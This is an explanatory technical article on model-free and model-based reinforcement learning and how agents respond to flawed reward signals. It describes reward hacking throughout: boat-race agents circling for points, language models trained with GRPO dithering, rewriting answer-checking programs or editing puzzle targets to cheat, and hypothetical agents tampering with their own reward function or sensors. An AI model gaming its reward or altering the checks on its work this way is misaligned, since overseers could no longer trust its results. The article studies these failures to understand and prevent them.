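# Model-based and model-free reinforcement learning and the problem of flawed reward signals

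## Markov decision processes, value functions and the reward signal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most numerical reward. The designer decides what earns reward but does not show the agent the correct actions. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play backgammon and Go, to control robots and, more recently, to train large language models. The idea of learning by trial and error came from the psychology of animal learning, and most of the mathematics came from the engineering theory of optimal control.

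Reinforcement learning works only as well as its reward signal. If the reward rises while the designer's task goes badly, an agent that is good at getting reward will be bad at the task, and further training can make it worse. The effect of a flawed reward depends partly on how the agent learns. Some agents learn only which actions have led to reward, while others learn to predict the world and plan with those predictions. The Markov decision process, a mathematical framework that Richard Bellman introduced in 1957, describes both kinds of agent.

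### States, actions and returns

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential decisions. At each step, the agent is in a state s and picks an action a. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state s′. The transition function T(s′|s,a) gives the probability of reaching s′ after taking action a in state s, and the reward function R(s,a,s′) gives the reward for that move. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, treats this as a restriction on the state rather than on the world, because the state has to contain everything about the past that still affects the future.

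One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It has two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the battery is low) go back to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the robot searches on a low battery, the battery may die, in which case somebody has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. A short table of probabilities and rewards describes the whole problem. Larger problems have the same form, and their actions can range from tiny adjustments of a motor's voltage to deciding whether to go to graduate school.

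The agent's aim is a large total of reward over the long run. For a task with a natural end, such as a game, a plain sum will do. For a task that goes on indefinitely the sum could be infinite, so the usual remedy is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The discounted total, or return, is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ = 0 the agent cares about the next reward only. As γ approaches 1 it becomes more and more far-sighted.

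The return equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step onwards, and most of the later theory relies on this property. If the reward is c at every step for ever, then G = c + γG, so G = c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, the return is 10.

### Value functions and the Bellman equations

A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The value function V^π(s) measures how good state s is under π, as the expected return from starting there and following π. The function Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in s, regardless of what π would choose there, and then following π.

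Since each return contains the next one, each value contains the values of the states that may follow. This is the Bellman equation:

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) [ R(s,a,s′) + γV^π(s′) ]

In words, the value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands, averaged over the actions the policy might take and the states that might result. The version for Q fixes the first action and averages over the rest:

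Q^π(s,a) = Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) [ R(s,a,s′) + γ Σₐ′ π(a′|s′) Q^π(s′,a′) ]

Both equations evaluate a policy that somebody has already chosen. To describe the best possible policy, replace the average over the agent's own actions with a maximum:

V∗(s) = maxₐ Q∗(s,a)

Q∗(s,a) = Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) [ R(s,a,s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q∗(s′,a′) ]

These are the Bellman optimality equations. For an MDP with finitely many states and actions and γ below 1, they have exactly one solution, and at least one policy achieves it. With n states, the equations for V∗ are n equations in n unknowns, so a computer could in principle solve them, but in practice this is rarely possible. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving it this way would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. Learning algorithms approximate the solution instead.

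An agent that has only V∗ knows how good each state is, but to choose an action it also needs T to predict where each action leads. Q∗ already includes this one-step lookahead, so an agent that has Q∗ can take the action with the largest value without knowing how its environment works.

The reward function R is the only part of these equations that specifies the designer's task. If R is wrong, the equations still have a solution, but the resulting policy is optimal for a task the designer did not intend.

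### What the framework assumes about reward

Sutton and Barto say the designer must supply rewards such that an agent that maximises them also achieves the designer's goals. This assumes that a designer can score the states of the world so that collecting the most reward amounts to doing the task. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) list this among the assumptions of the MDP framework, and it is the one they set out to question in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*.

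Is that possible even in principle? Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that it is: whatever people mean by a goal, they could restate it as obtaining the largest expected total of one incoming number. The answer turns out to depend on what counts as a goal. If the goal is a particular way of behaving, the hypothesis is trivially true, as *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out. Pay +1 whenever the agent does what the desired policy would do, and −1 otherwise. (A designer who could write that reward function would already have the policy, so this is not much practical help.)

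If a goal is a set of preferences over outcomes, the reward hypothesis holds only sometimes. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* proves that preferences can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the usual consistency conditions for choices between gambles, and still not fit a simple sum of rewards. They may need a second signal that multiplies the rewards. The sum is enough only if the preferences also satisfy a further axiom, additivity. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also states conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, and these exclude some things people might care about. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), anyone who writes a goal as a reward can no longer treat two outcomes as incomparable, or two values as impossible to weigh on one scale.

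These limits matter for the theory of goals, but problems also arise with much simpler goals, even one as easy to write as a reward function as "keep the floor clean". A cleaning robot can still go wrong if the designer wrote down a slightly different function or if the reward value was changed before it reached the learning algorithm.

That second possibility conflicts with another assumption, about where the reward comes from. The textbook treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. This always includes the computation of the reward, even when it runs on a chip inside the robot's own body, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. This is a sensible way to separate agent from environment, but the agent's actions can affect its environment. The definition therefore leaves open whether the agent could change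 the reward computation through a series of ordinary actions, such as walking to a computer and typing.

### From the world to the number

Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish the intended reward, a score that would correctly track the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, the number the agent receives. A physical chain of parts, called the reward process, produces the observed reward.

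In a cleaning robot, the chain might start with a camera that photographs the floor. A program, the implemented reward function, computes a number from the picture, perhaps the drop in visible dirt since the last picture. The number reaches the learning algorithm through some channel, such as a location in memory. Because good reward functions are hard to write from scratch, a person is often involved too. The owner rates the robot's work, and the ratings are used to train or correct the program. The intended reward appears nowhere in this chain, and the designer hopes that the number the learning algorithm receives will match it.

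One way the match can fail is reward misspecification, where the reward function scores some behaviour differently from the intended reward even though every part works and nobody has interfered. In one of the textbook's exercises, a designer gives a maze-running robot +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, adds up the rewards without discounting, and finds that the robot does not get better at escaping. A robot that escapes in ten steps and one that takes ten thousand both score 1, so the reward does not favour the faster one. A reward of −1 for every step before escape would favour the faster robot.

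Specification gaming occurs when an agent earns high observed reward through behaviour the designer did not intend, without tampering with the reward process. The maze robot exploited nothing, so its behaviour was not specification gaming. Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, because it might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. The gaming in this example is the program's behaviour, which exploits the misspecification in its reward function.

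In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the reward function itself or the feedback that trains it. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. Everitt and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a capable agent that uses this bug to maximise the score directly. In another of their hypothetical examples, an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own update, with a reward function that always gives the maximum reward.

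In input tampering, an agent falsifies the inputs to its reward function but leaves the function itself unchanged. A comment under the forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* gives the example of a cleaning robot that loses reward whenever its camera detects rubbish, so it destroys the camera. The reward function still computes correctly, but its input no longer reflects the state of the floor.

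These cases are not always easy to tell apart. If the robot sweeps the rubbish under a rug, this looks like gaming because it has not touched the camera, but it has also kept the camera from seeing the rubbish. Everitt and colleagues define tampering with the inputs as influencing the reward function's information *inappropriately*, and what is inappropriate depends on what the designer was counting on. Tampering with the reward function is even harder to identify, since a standard MDP does not mark any part of the environment as "the reward function". Somebody has to add that label before anyone can say whether the agent tampered with it.

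The vocabulary is not settled either. "Reward hacking" is most useful as the umbrella term for raising observed reward at the expense of intended reward, by gaming or by tampering, though *Clarifying wireheading terminology* uses it as another name for gaming alone. The meaning of "wireheading" varies even more. That post limits it to direct interference with the signal on its way into the learning algorithm, such as overwriting the memory location that holds the reward. One commenter there would use it for every kind of tampering, and Everitt and colleagues mention its use for tampering with the reward program or its output. All these uses include an agent taking direct control of its own reward signal, the extreme case of reward tampering.

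The "wire" in "wireheading" was originally a real wire. Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* that rats would work for small electric currents delivered to their brains. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) reprints Olds's account of two such rats. One pressed a lever for the current about once every five seconds. The other had gone a day without food, but it stopped where the current came on and never reached the mash further along.

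### A robot and a switch

A small example shows how the observed and intended rewards can differ. At each step, a robot in a workroom can clean or press a switch. Cleaning gives observed and intended rewards of 1 each, and the robot stays in the workroom. If it presses the switch, both rewards are 0 on that step and the robot moves to a second state, where it idles forever. In that state, its observed reward is 3 per step, but its intended reward is 0 because it is not cleaning. The discount factor is 0.9.

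Cleaning forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 by either measure. A robot already in the second state earns 3 per step forever, which is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. The robot in the workroom is one step away from that state and earns nothing on that step, so pressing the switch is worth 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27.

| Behaviour | Value in observed reward | Value in intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean for ever | 10 | 10 |
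| Press the switch at once | 27 | 0 |

The optimal policy for the observed reward is to press immediately. Cleaning for even one more step first lowers the total to 1 + 0.9 × 27 = 25.3. Adding a bonus of any size to every step would not help the designer, because it would raise the value of both behaviours equally.

The robot's choice depends on the discount factor. Pressing is worth 3γ/(1 − γ) and cleaning 1/(1 − γ), so pressing is better whenever γ is above one third. A robot with a lower γ would keep cleaning, and the designer could not tell from watching it that the reward was still faulty.

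The switch in the example could trigger a bug in the scoring, rewrite the reward function, or feed the camera a picture of a spotless floor. The arithmetic is the same in each case, but the remedies differ.

Model-free and model-based robots would also come to press the switch in different ways. A model-free learner builds its policy or its values directly from the rewards it has experienced, without learning to predict the effects of its actions, so it has no particular reason to favor the switch until a press has produced a reward. A model-based learner has, or learns, a model that predicts those effects. If the model covers the switch and the reward that follows, the robot can calculate the figure of 27 before it has ever pressed the switch.

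## How model-free learners respond to a flawed reward

A model-free learner cannot predict what the switch will do. It keeps a table of values, or a policy, and adjusts it after each reward. The main algorithms use the reward at different points in that adjustment, which affects whether and how quickly a learner picks up an exploit.

### Temporal-difference learning

The simplest way to estimate V^π, the value function of a fixed policy, is to run the policy to the end of many episodes and average the returns. This is slow because each return adds up many random rewards, and it only works if the episodes end. Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates its estimate after every step instead. When the agent leaves state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, the update is

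V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The arrow means "replace the left side with the right side". The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The quantity in brackets is the TD error, the difference between the old estimate and a newer one that combines the reward just received with the estimated value of the next state. With γ = 0 this is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists use to model how animals learn to associate a signal with food.

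The reward appears once, inside the brackets, and changes only the estimate for the state the agent has just left. The estimates for earlier states change only when the agent passes through them again.

### Q-learning and SARSA

Values of states are not enough to choose actions without a model, so model-free agents usually apply the same idea to Q. SARSA, named after the sequence s, a, r, s′, a′, uses the action a′ that the agent takes next:

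Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Q-learning uses the best-looking next action, whether or not the agent takes it:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

SARSA is *on-policy*, meaning that it estimates the values of the policy the agent is following, including any random moves. Q-learning estimates the values of the best policy while the agent follows a different one, which makes it *off-policy*. It can therefore learn from old experience or from another system's logs, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, explains. A Q-learning robot could learn about the switch from the records of another robot that pressed it.

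*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a test environment in which the agent can drink a flask of whisky on the way to its goal. The drink earns a small reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random. A deep Q-learning agent drank the whisky, while a SARSA version of the same agent learned to avoid it. Q-learning's update takes a maximum over actions, so it values the state after the drink as if the agent would act perfectly from then on, whereas SARSA's estimate includes the effect of the random moves. The same difference affects what each algorithm learns when the agent can change its own reward function.

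In both rules, the reward raises or lowers the value of one action in one state. Neither rule has a term for the source of the reward, so 3 points from a scoring bug change the table exactly as 3 points from doing the task properly would.

### The switch under Q-learning

The robot described earlier can either clean for 1 point per step or press a switch, earn nothing on that step, and then idle forever at 3 points per step. In this example, γ = 0.9, η = 0.5, and every value starts at 0.

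Suppose the robot cleans first. The value of cleaning rises to 0.5, then 0.975, and reaches 9.94 after a hundred steps, close to its limit of 10. The value of pressing is still 0 because the robot has never pressed. A robot that always took the highest-valued action would clean forever.

Most Q-learning agents therefore explore. A common method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε and the highest-valued action otherwise. Suppose a random choice makes the robot press the switch. The press itself earns 0 and the state beyond has no learned value, so the update is

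0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0

The first press leaves no trace on the value of pressing. But the robot is now in the second state, and each step there raises that state's value, to 1.5, then 2.925, and eventually to 30. Someone then carries the robot back to the workroom (the updates ignore the carrying). The next time it happens to press, the value of pressing becomes

0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 30 − 0) = 13.5

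This is more than cleaning's 10. From now on the robot presses by choice, and the value climbs through 20.25 towards 27.

If someone fetches the robot after ten steps, the second state's value has reached only about 12, and the next press raises the switch's value to 5.4, still below that of cleaning. The robot must idle for 27 steps before a single further press can raise the switch's value above cleaning's. Shorter stays only delay the change, because the second state keeps its value between visits and each accidental press adds to it.

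When more states separate an action from its payoff, the payoff takes longer to affect the action's value. *Reinforcement Learning* uses the example of a corridor of three cells with a reward of 1 at the end, γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 1. After one episode, only the last cell's forward move has a positive value, 1. The middle cell's forward move reaches 0.9 in the second episode, and the first cell's reaches 0.81 in the third. Methods that add up several real rewards before each update credit earlier actions sooner, and would give the switch some credit on the first press.

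### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992, runs the current policy for an episode and then makes this update for each action taken:

θ ← θ + η G ∇ log π(a|s)

The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make action a more likely in state s, and G is the return from that step onwards. The reward therefore scales the update. Most versions multiply by G − b instead of G, where the baseline b is an estimate of the usual return from that state. An action then becomes more likely if its return is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

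Two later versions dominate current practice. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far one batch of experience can move the policy: once an action's probability has changed by a set ratio, the update stops pushing it further that way. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for language models, needs no separate estimate of value. It samples a group of attempts at the same task and scores each one against the group:

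score = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the robot instead learns by policy gradient, it can come to press in nearly every run. For simplicity, assume each run either starts with a press, initially with probability 0.01, or consists only of cleaning. In about 99 runs out of 100, the robot cleans and earns about the average return, so the policy barely changes. In the remaining run it presses and collects much more than average, and the update makes pressing more likely. The next batch contains more presses, which make pressing more likely again, until nearly every run starts with one. Because the update uses the rewards that followed the press, the robot can learn from the payoff of its first press, which it could not do under one-step Q-learning. But the run must be long enough to include that payoff. If runs lasted a single step, pressing would earn 0 and cleaning would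 earn 1, so training would make pressing rarer.

Under GRPO, a group of 16 runs has about a 15% chance of containing a press, and a group of 64 has about a 47% chance. If every run cleans, all the rewards are equal and the policy doesn't change. If one run in 16 presses, its reward is almost four standard deviations above the group mean. This holds whether the reward for pressing is 27 or 11, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

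### What decides whether a learner finds an exploit

A model-free learner has to find an exploit by chance before reward can reinforce it. The likelihood of this depends first on exploration. With two actions and ε = 0.1, a robot that prefers cleaning presses the switch on about 5% of steps, and will almost certainly press it within a hundred steps. If the exploit needed five moves in a row, each with probability 5%, the chance of completing it on a given try would be about one in three million. A bug that needs a precise sequence of moves can therefore remain in a game for a whole training run without affecting the agent.

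A tabular learner updates each entry separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so reinforcing an exploit in one state can make similar behaviour more likely in states the agent has never visited. This generalisation can also help the designer, because reinforcing the intended behaviour in one state can make it more likely in others.

According to the best-known theorem about Q-learning, an agent's values converge to Q∗ if it keeps them in a table, tries every action in every state infinitely often, and shrinks its learning rate suitably. Under these conditions, the robot in the two-state workroom is guaranteed to learn to press the switch. The guarantee does not extend to large tasks, where an agent cannot come close to meeting the second condition. In backgammon, for example, it could not realistically visit every state even once.

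Large tasks also need neural networks instead of tables, and then the guarantee no longer holds. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a seven-state example, due to Leemon Baird, in which every reward is 0 and the correct value of every state is 0, yet off-policy TD learning drives the parameters of the value estimate to infinity. Engineers can make training more stable, for example by computing the targets from an older, frozen copy of the network. But designers have no theorem that predicts whether a large model-free agent will find a given exploit. If an agent has behaved well so far, the reward may be sound, or the agent may not yet have tried the actions that would exploit a flaw.

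### Boat races and other small worlds

A well-known exploit comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that circled in a lagoon, repeatedly knocking over three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that the score reflected progress in the race.

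DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to *reward shaping*, which means giving small rewards on the way to a goal so that the agent does not have to find the goal by luck. Such rewards can change which policy is optimal unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that the agent loses the reward for reaching a place when it leaves, so going in circles earns nothing. In CoastRunners, the targets gave rewards again on every circuit, so going in circles kept earning points. Shaping also helps explain why exploits like this are easy to find, because the designer has put rewards where an agent that is still moving almost at random will run into them.

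*AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a small version of the race, on a square track around a wall. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) gives the rewards as −1 for every step and +3 for entering an arrow tile clockwise. An agent can step on and off one arrow tile for ever, gaining 3 − 2 = 1 every two steps. A full lap takes eight steps, crosses four arrows and gains 12 − 8 = 4, the same amount per step. The reward therefore does not distinguish the exploit from the lap, and the exploit takes only two moves to discover.

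Both model-free agents in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, A2C (policy gradient) and Rainbow (Q-learning), learned to dither in this way. They also learned to take a forbidden shortcut when a supervisor was absent, and to alter what they observed in a tomato garden instead of watering the plants. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a similar test in which a robot can remove dirt or hide it from a cheap sensor. A deep Q-network trained on the sensor's reward came close to the maximum observed reward but never achieved the true objective. Penalising the behaviours behind the exploit removed it and restored much of the real performance, but this only works for exploits the designer already knows about.

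These worlds are small enough for random moves to reach everything. Language models differ because they already have strong habits before they receive any reward. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the gridworlds to text and used GRPO to train models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, the models did badly on every measure. After training on the boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned about 22 points of observed reward per episode and roughly 0 on the hidden score for progress round the track. A much larger model without this training completed laps, earning 24 points of observed reward and 48 on the hidden score. The trained models earned almost as much observed reward by dithering as the larger model did by completing laps, so they had little incentive to stop.

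Exploration was again the problem, but this time the models explored too little. They found the two-step loop at once and never sampled a complete lap, so GRPO had none to reinforce. On the forbidden short cut, prompting the model to look for alternatives only delayed the exploit, and giving it a longer record of its own moves did not help. Across the tasks, a small bonus for randomness had almost no effect on the exploits, while a bonus ten times larger made the models produce incoherent text.

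The smaller models also failed at a task with a correct reward. On an island where every step lost them a point, they learned to walk into the water. Drowning ended the episode and stopped the penalties, which gave a better score than wandering without finding the goal.

### How rare an exploit can be

If reinforcement amplifies behavior the policy already shows, an exploit's initial frequency should affect how soon it becomes dominant. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested this by secretly rewarding a one-billion-parameter model for using a particular word in stories about an ancient forest, with a separate training run for each word.

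| Secretly rewarded word | Share of stories containing it before training | Training steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is too rare for training to amplify, but its experiment supports this only for exploits that appear during the run. At 128 samples per step, "Tuesday" appeared about once every five steps even at the start. A one-in-a-million exploit would have had about a 1% chance of appearing in a hundred-step run of 12,800 samples.

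Competition from the real task also slowed the learning of the hidden reward. In another set of runs, the model had to follow writing instructions, and the hidden reward was for using the word "silver". When the instructions were so strict that the model almost never scored on them, "silver" appeared in half of the answers after 38 steps. When the model could improve on the instructions gradually, this took 77 steps.

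Factors other than a behaviour's initial frequency also affect how soon it becomes common in training. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 GRPO runs on programming problems whose tests the models could cheat, and noted when at least half of the answers first contained cheating. Some models that cheated more often before training took longer to reach that point. Prime Intellect had changed only the word, while Deng and colleagues compared different models and training recipes. Drawing more answers per problem could make cheating reach that level sooner, as the arithmetic of groups suggests. Putting the easy problems first could have the same effect, possibly because it left the hard ones for the end, where correct answers were too rare to compete with cheating.

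The onset also varied by chance between runs of the same recipe. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to predict the typical onset in five more, the prediction was off by 24% on average. One clean training run is therefore weak evidence that a recipe is safe.

A model can also learn an exploit before reinforcement learning starts. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the program that checks the answer in another, and let them edit both. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, while the others got better at the puzzles. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to cheat. These models almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but most of the larger ones soon learned to, and one ended up cheating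 on 96% of problems. A Llama model of similar size never learned to cheat.

The examples also influenced how the models cheated. The model that reached 96% almost always rewrote the checking program, a method shown in its fine-tuning data. A model that had discovered cheating by itself changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. Both methods earned the same reward, and training strengthened whichever one the model had already tried. This is one reason to distinguish the claim that training reinforces rewarded behaviour from the claim that trained agents pursue reward.

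### A capped reward and a reset button

One proposed safeguard is to cap the reward at a small fixed amount, which should leave an agent little to gain by gaming it. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this with a "homeostatic" reward modelled on drives such as hunger. Needs build up over time, and the agent earns reward by relieving them.

The agent had three needs, which it relieved by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. Each need h lay between 0 and 1 and started at 0.5. The total drive was the sum of their squares,

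D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

so D started at 0.75. The reward at each step was the fall in D during that step. Over an episode these differences cancel, leaving the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so no behaviour can collect more than 0.75 in total. The agent also earned an ordinary task reward of between 0.1 and 1 for reaching its goal, with more for reaching it sooner.

Metoyer then added a reset action that set all three needs to zero. This is input tampering, because the reward function takes the need levels as input. The action carried no penalty, and the agent could use it at any time. Even so, the agent could not maximise its reward by abandoning the task. An agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75. On each of 200 sampled layouts, an agent that used the reset once or twice and also reached the goal could earn at least 1.46.

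PPO agents still almost always failed when they had the reset action. In a task where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, they learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs with the reset action and 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with it and 20 of 20 without it. The homeostatic reward itself was helpful. With one common training setting, agents solved the first task in 20 of 20 runs with the homeostatic reward and no reset, in 11 of 20 with the task reward alone, and in 1 of 20 with the reset available.

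These agents' choices stayed almost random. With slowly growing needs, they pressed reset on 6–10% of steps, less than the 14% expected from choosing evenly among seven actions. Metoyer concludes that PPO failed to learn the task. The suggested reason, which Metoyer did not test, is that an agent acting at random with a reset button already collects most of the 0.75. It would then have little left to gain from the needs, and the frequent small rewards for pressing would obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal.

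Penalizing each button press solved the problem when the penalty was large enough. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 runs succeeded. With a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did, although Metoyer had predicted that the agents would keep pressing and failing at that level.

Some agents without the button found another exploit: repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again to relieve the same need. This became more common as the needs grew faster, rising from 0 of 20 runs at the slower rates to 18 of 20 at one of the faster ones. The exploit left the other two needs near their maximum, and the agents that Metoyer examined ended their episodes with a negative total from the homeostatic reward. In the second task, agents tried the same exploit early in training, but almost all of them later stopped.

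The study covers two small tasks and essentially one configuration of PPO. Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages randomness, which could matter a great deal for policies that stayed so random. Still, the study shows that the optimal policy for a flawed reward may not predict what a model-free agent will do. The agents did worse than the optimal policy by both the observed and the intended reward. Metoyer also computed the optimal policy on a smaller, simplified grid, using a complete model of the grid. When needs grew slowly, this policy pressed reset once, on the first step, and then went straight to the goal.

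## How model-based learners respond to a flawed reward

A model-based learner makes the same kind of calculation as Metoyer did for the simplified grid, but it usually has to learn the model first.

A model-based agent records what follows each of its actions and fits a model to those records. The model predicts the next state and, in most systems, the next reward. The agent then runs the model forward from a starting state to produce simulated futures (rollouts). It either takes the first action of the best-scoring rollout or uses the rollouts to train a policy. Its new behaviour produces new records, which it uses to update the model.

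Besides the flaws that any learner's reward can have, this adds another source of error: the agent's model may mispredict the observed reward.

### Dyna, MuZero and Dreamer

Sutton's Dyna (1991) is the simplest example. Krueger and Griffiths (2018), in *Shaping Model-Free Reinforcement-Learning with Model-Based Pseudorewards*, describe a version that runs Q-learning as usual but also stores every transition and reward. After each real step, it picks some stored state-action pairs at random and updates their values again, as if the agent had just repeated them.

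With Dyna, the workroom robot needs only one accidental press to learn to use the switch, whereas plain Q-learning needed at least two. Once the robot has idled long enough to value the second state at 30, replaying the stored press raises the value of pressing above the value of cleaning.

MuZero, which DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2020, learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given a simulator of their rules. Its model predicts the next reward, the value of the resulting position and the moves worth considering, which are all that planning needs. It does not predict what the board or screen will look like. Before each move, MuZero searches a tree of possible continuations and scores each one by adding the predicted rewards along the way to the estimated value of the position where the search stopped.

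Dreamer uses its model to train a policy, and does no search when it acts. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presented the third version, DreamerV3. Its learned model, usually called a *world model*, encodes each observation as a compact representation and predicts how that representation will change, what reward will come and whether the episode will continue. A policy network, the actor, is trained inside the world model for 16 simulated steps at a time, starting from situations in the agent's stored experience. A value network, the critic, estimates the return. With one configuration, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a staged curriculum.

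The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the target for this kind of training as

G_t = r̂_t + γ [ (1 − λ) V(z_{t+1}) + λ G_{t+1} ]

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, z is a simulated state and V is the critic's estimate. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the target relies on the simulation. With λ = 0, the target uses one predicted reward and then the critic. With λ = 1, it adds up predicted rewards to the end of the rollout and uses the critic only there. Real rewards do not appear in the formula and influence the actor only through the reward predictor and the critic, which the agent trains partly on stored experience.

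Training inside a learned model has become the standard approach. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, say that state-of-the-art model-based methods train policies on simulated rollouts scored by a learned reward model. Dreamer's design remains a common base. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, experiments with DreamerV3 and two relatives that replace its recurrent network with newer architectures. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap's Dreamer 4 (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*) learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data, without practicing in the game.

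In robotics, the world model is often a video generator. In *GroundedDream*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The policy proposes movements, the generator predicts a video of the result, and a separate network classifies whether the robot in the video succeeded. GRPO then reinforces the successful attempts. In one simulated test, this raised a policy's average success rate from 53.3% to 90.0%.

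### The blurred boundary with model-free learning

These systems often use model-free updates. Dreamer trains its actor with REINFORCE, and Liu and colleagues use GRPO. Both methods would work the same way on real experience. Conversely, many model-free agents use *experience replay*, storing past transitions and learning from them repeatedly, much as Dyna does. *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) treats the store as a simple model that is perfectly accurate about everything the agent has observed but contains nothing else.

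A learned model is therefore most useful when it can predict transitions the agent has not experienced. Young and colleagues prove a version of this for deterministic environments with a known reward function. Suppose an agent starts with a set of candidate models, each implying its own Q∗. The agent could discard every model that contradicts its data, or every Q∗ that violates the Bellman equation on that data. The first method never leaves more candidates for Q∗ than the second, and sometimes leaves fewer. If the models are unrestricted tables, however, the two methods leave the same candidates, because a table entry for one action does not constrain the entry for any other.

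They also tested this on mazes of nine cells. The training data covered every move in mazes with one wall, but only the moves along the correct path in mazes with two walls. A deep Q-network that learned directly from the data chose wrong moves in some cells of the two-wall mazes. The same kind of network succeeded when it learned from a model's predictions, because the model had learned how walls block movement. When the data covered only the cell farthest from the goal, learning from single-step predictions also failed, but learning from ten-step rollouts succeeded.

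The workroom robot faces the same limitation. If its model is a table and it has never pressed the switch, the entry for pressing is blank and it cannot plan to press. It can only foresee the payoff if its model generalises from something else, such as another robot's records or its own experience with similar switches. (Whether a large language model, which has learned about many things it has never done, counts as model-based is harder to settle.)

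### Three ways to score a simulated future

If the robot's model correctly predicts that pressing the switch leads to the second state, where the robot will idle forever, its choice depends on how it scores that future.

The robot could add up the reward signal it expects to receive. This gives the same totals as before, 27 for pressing and 10 for cleaning, so the robot presses without ever having tried it. Looking two steps ahead is enough, because pressing and then idling is worth 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while cleaning twice is worth 1.9. A robot that looks only one step ahead prefers to clean, because the press itself earns nothing.

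Alternatively, the robot could apply its *present* reward function to the predicted states. Suppose the switch replaces the reward function with one that always returns 3. The robot predicts this change but still scores the predicted states with its present function. The second state scores 0 because it contains no cleaning, so pressing is worth 0 and the robot cleans. This is current-reward-function optimisation, which Everitt and colleagues analyse formally.

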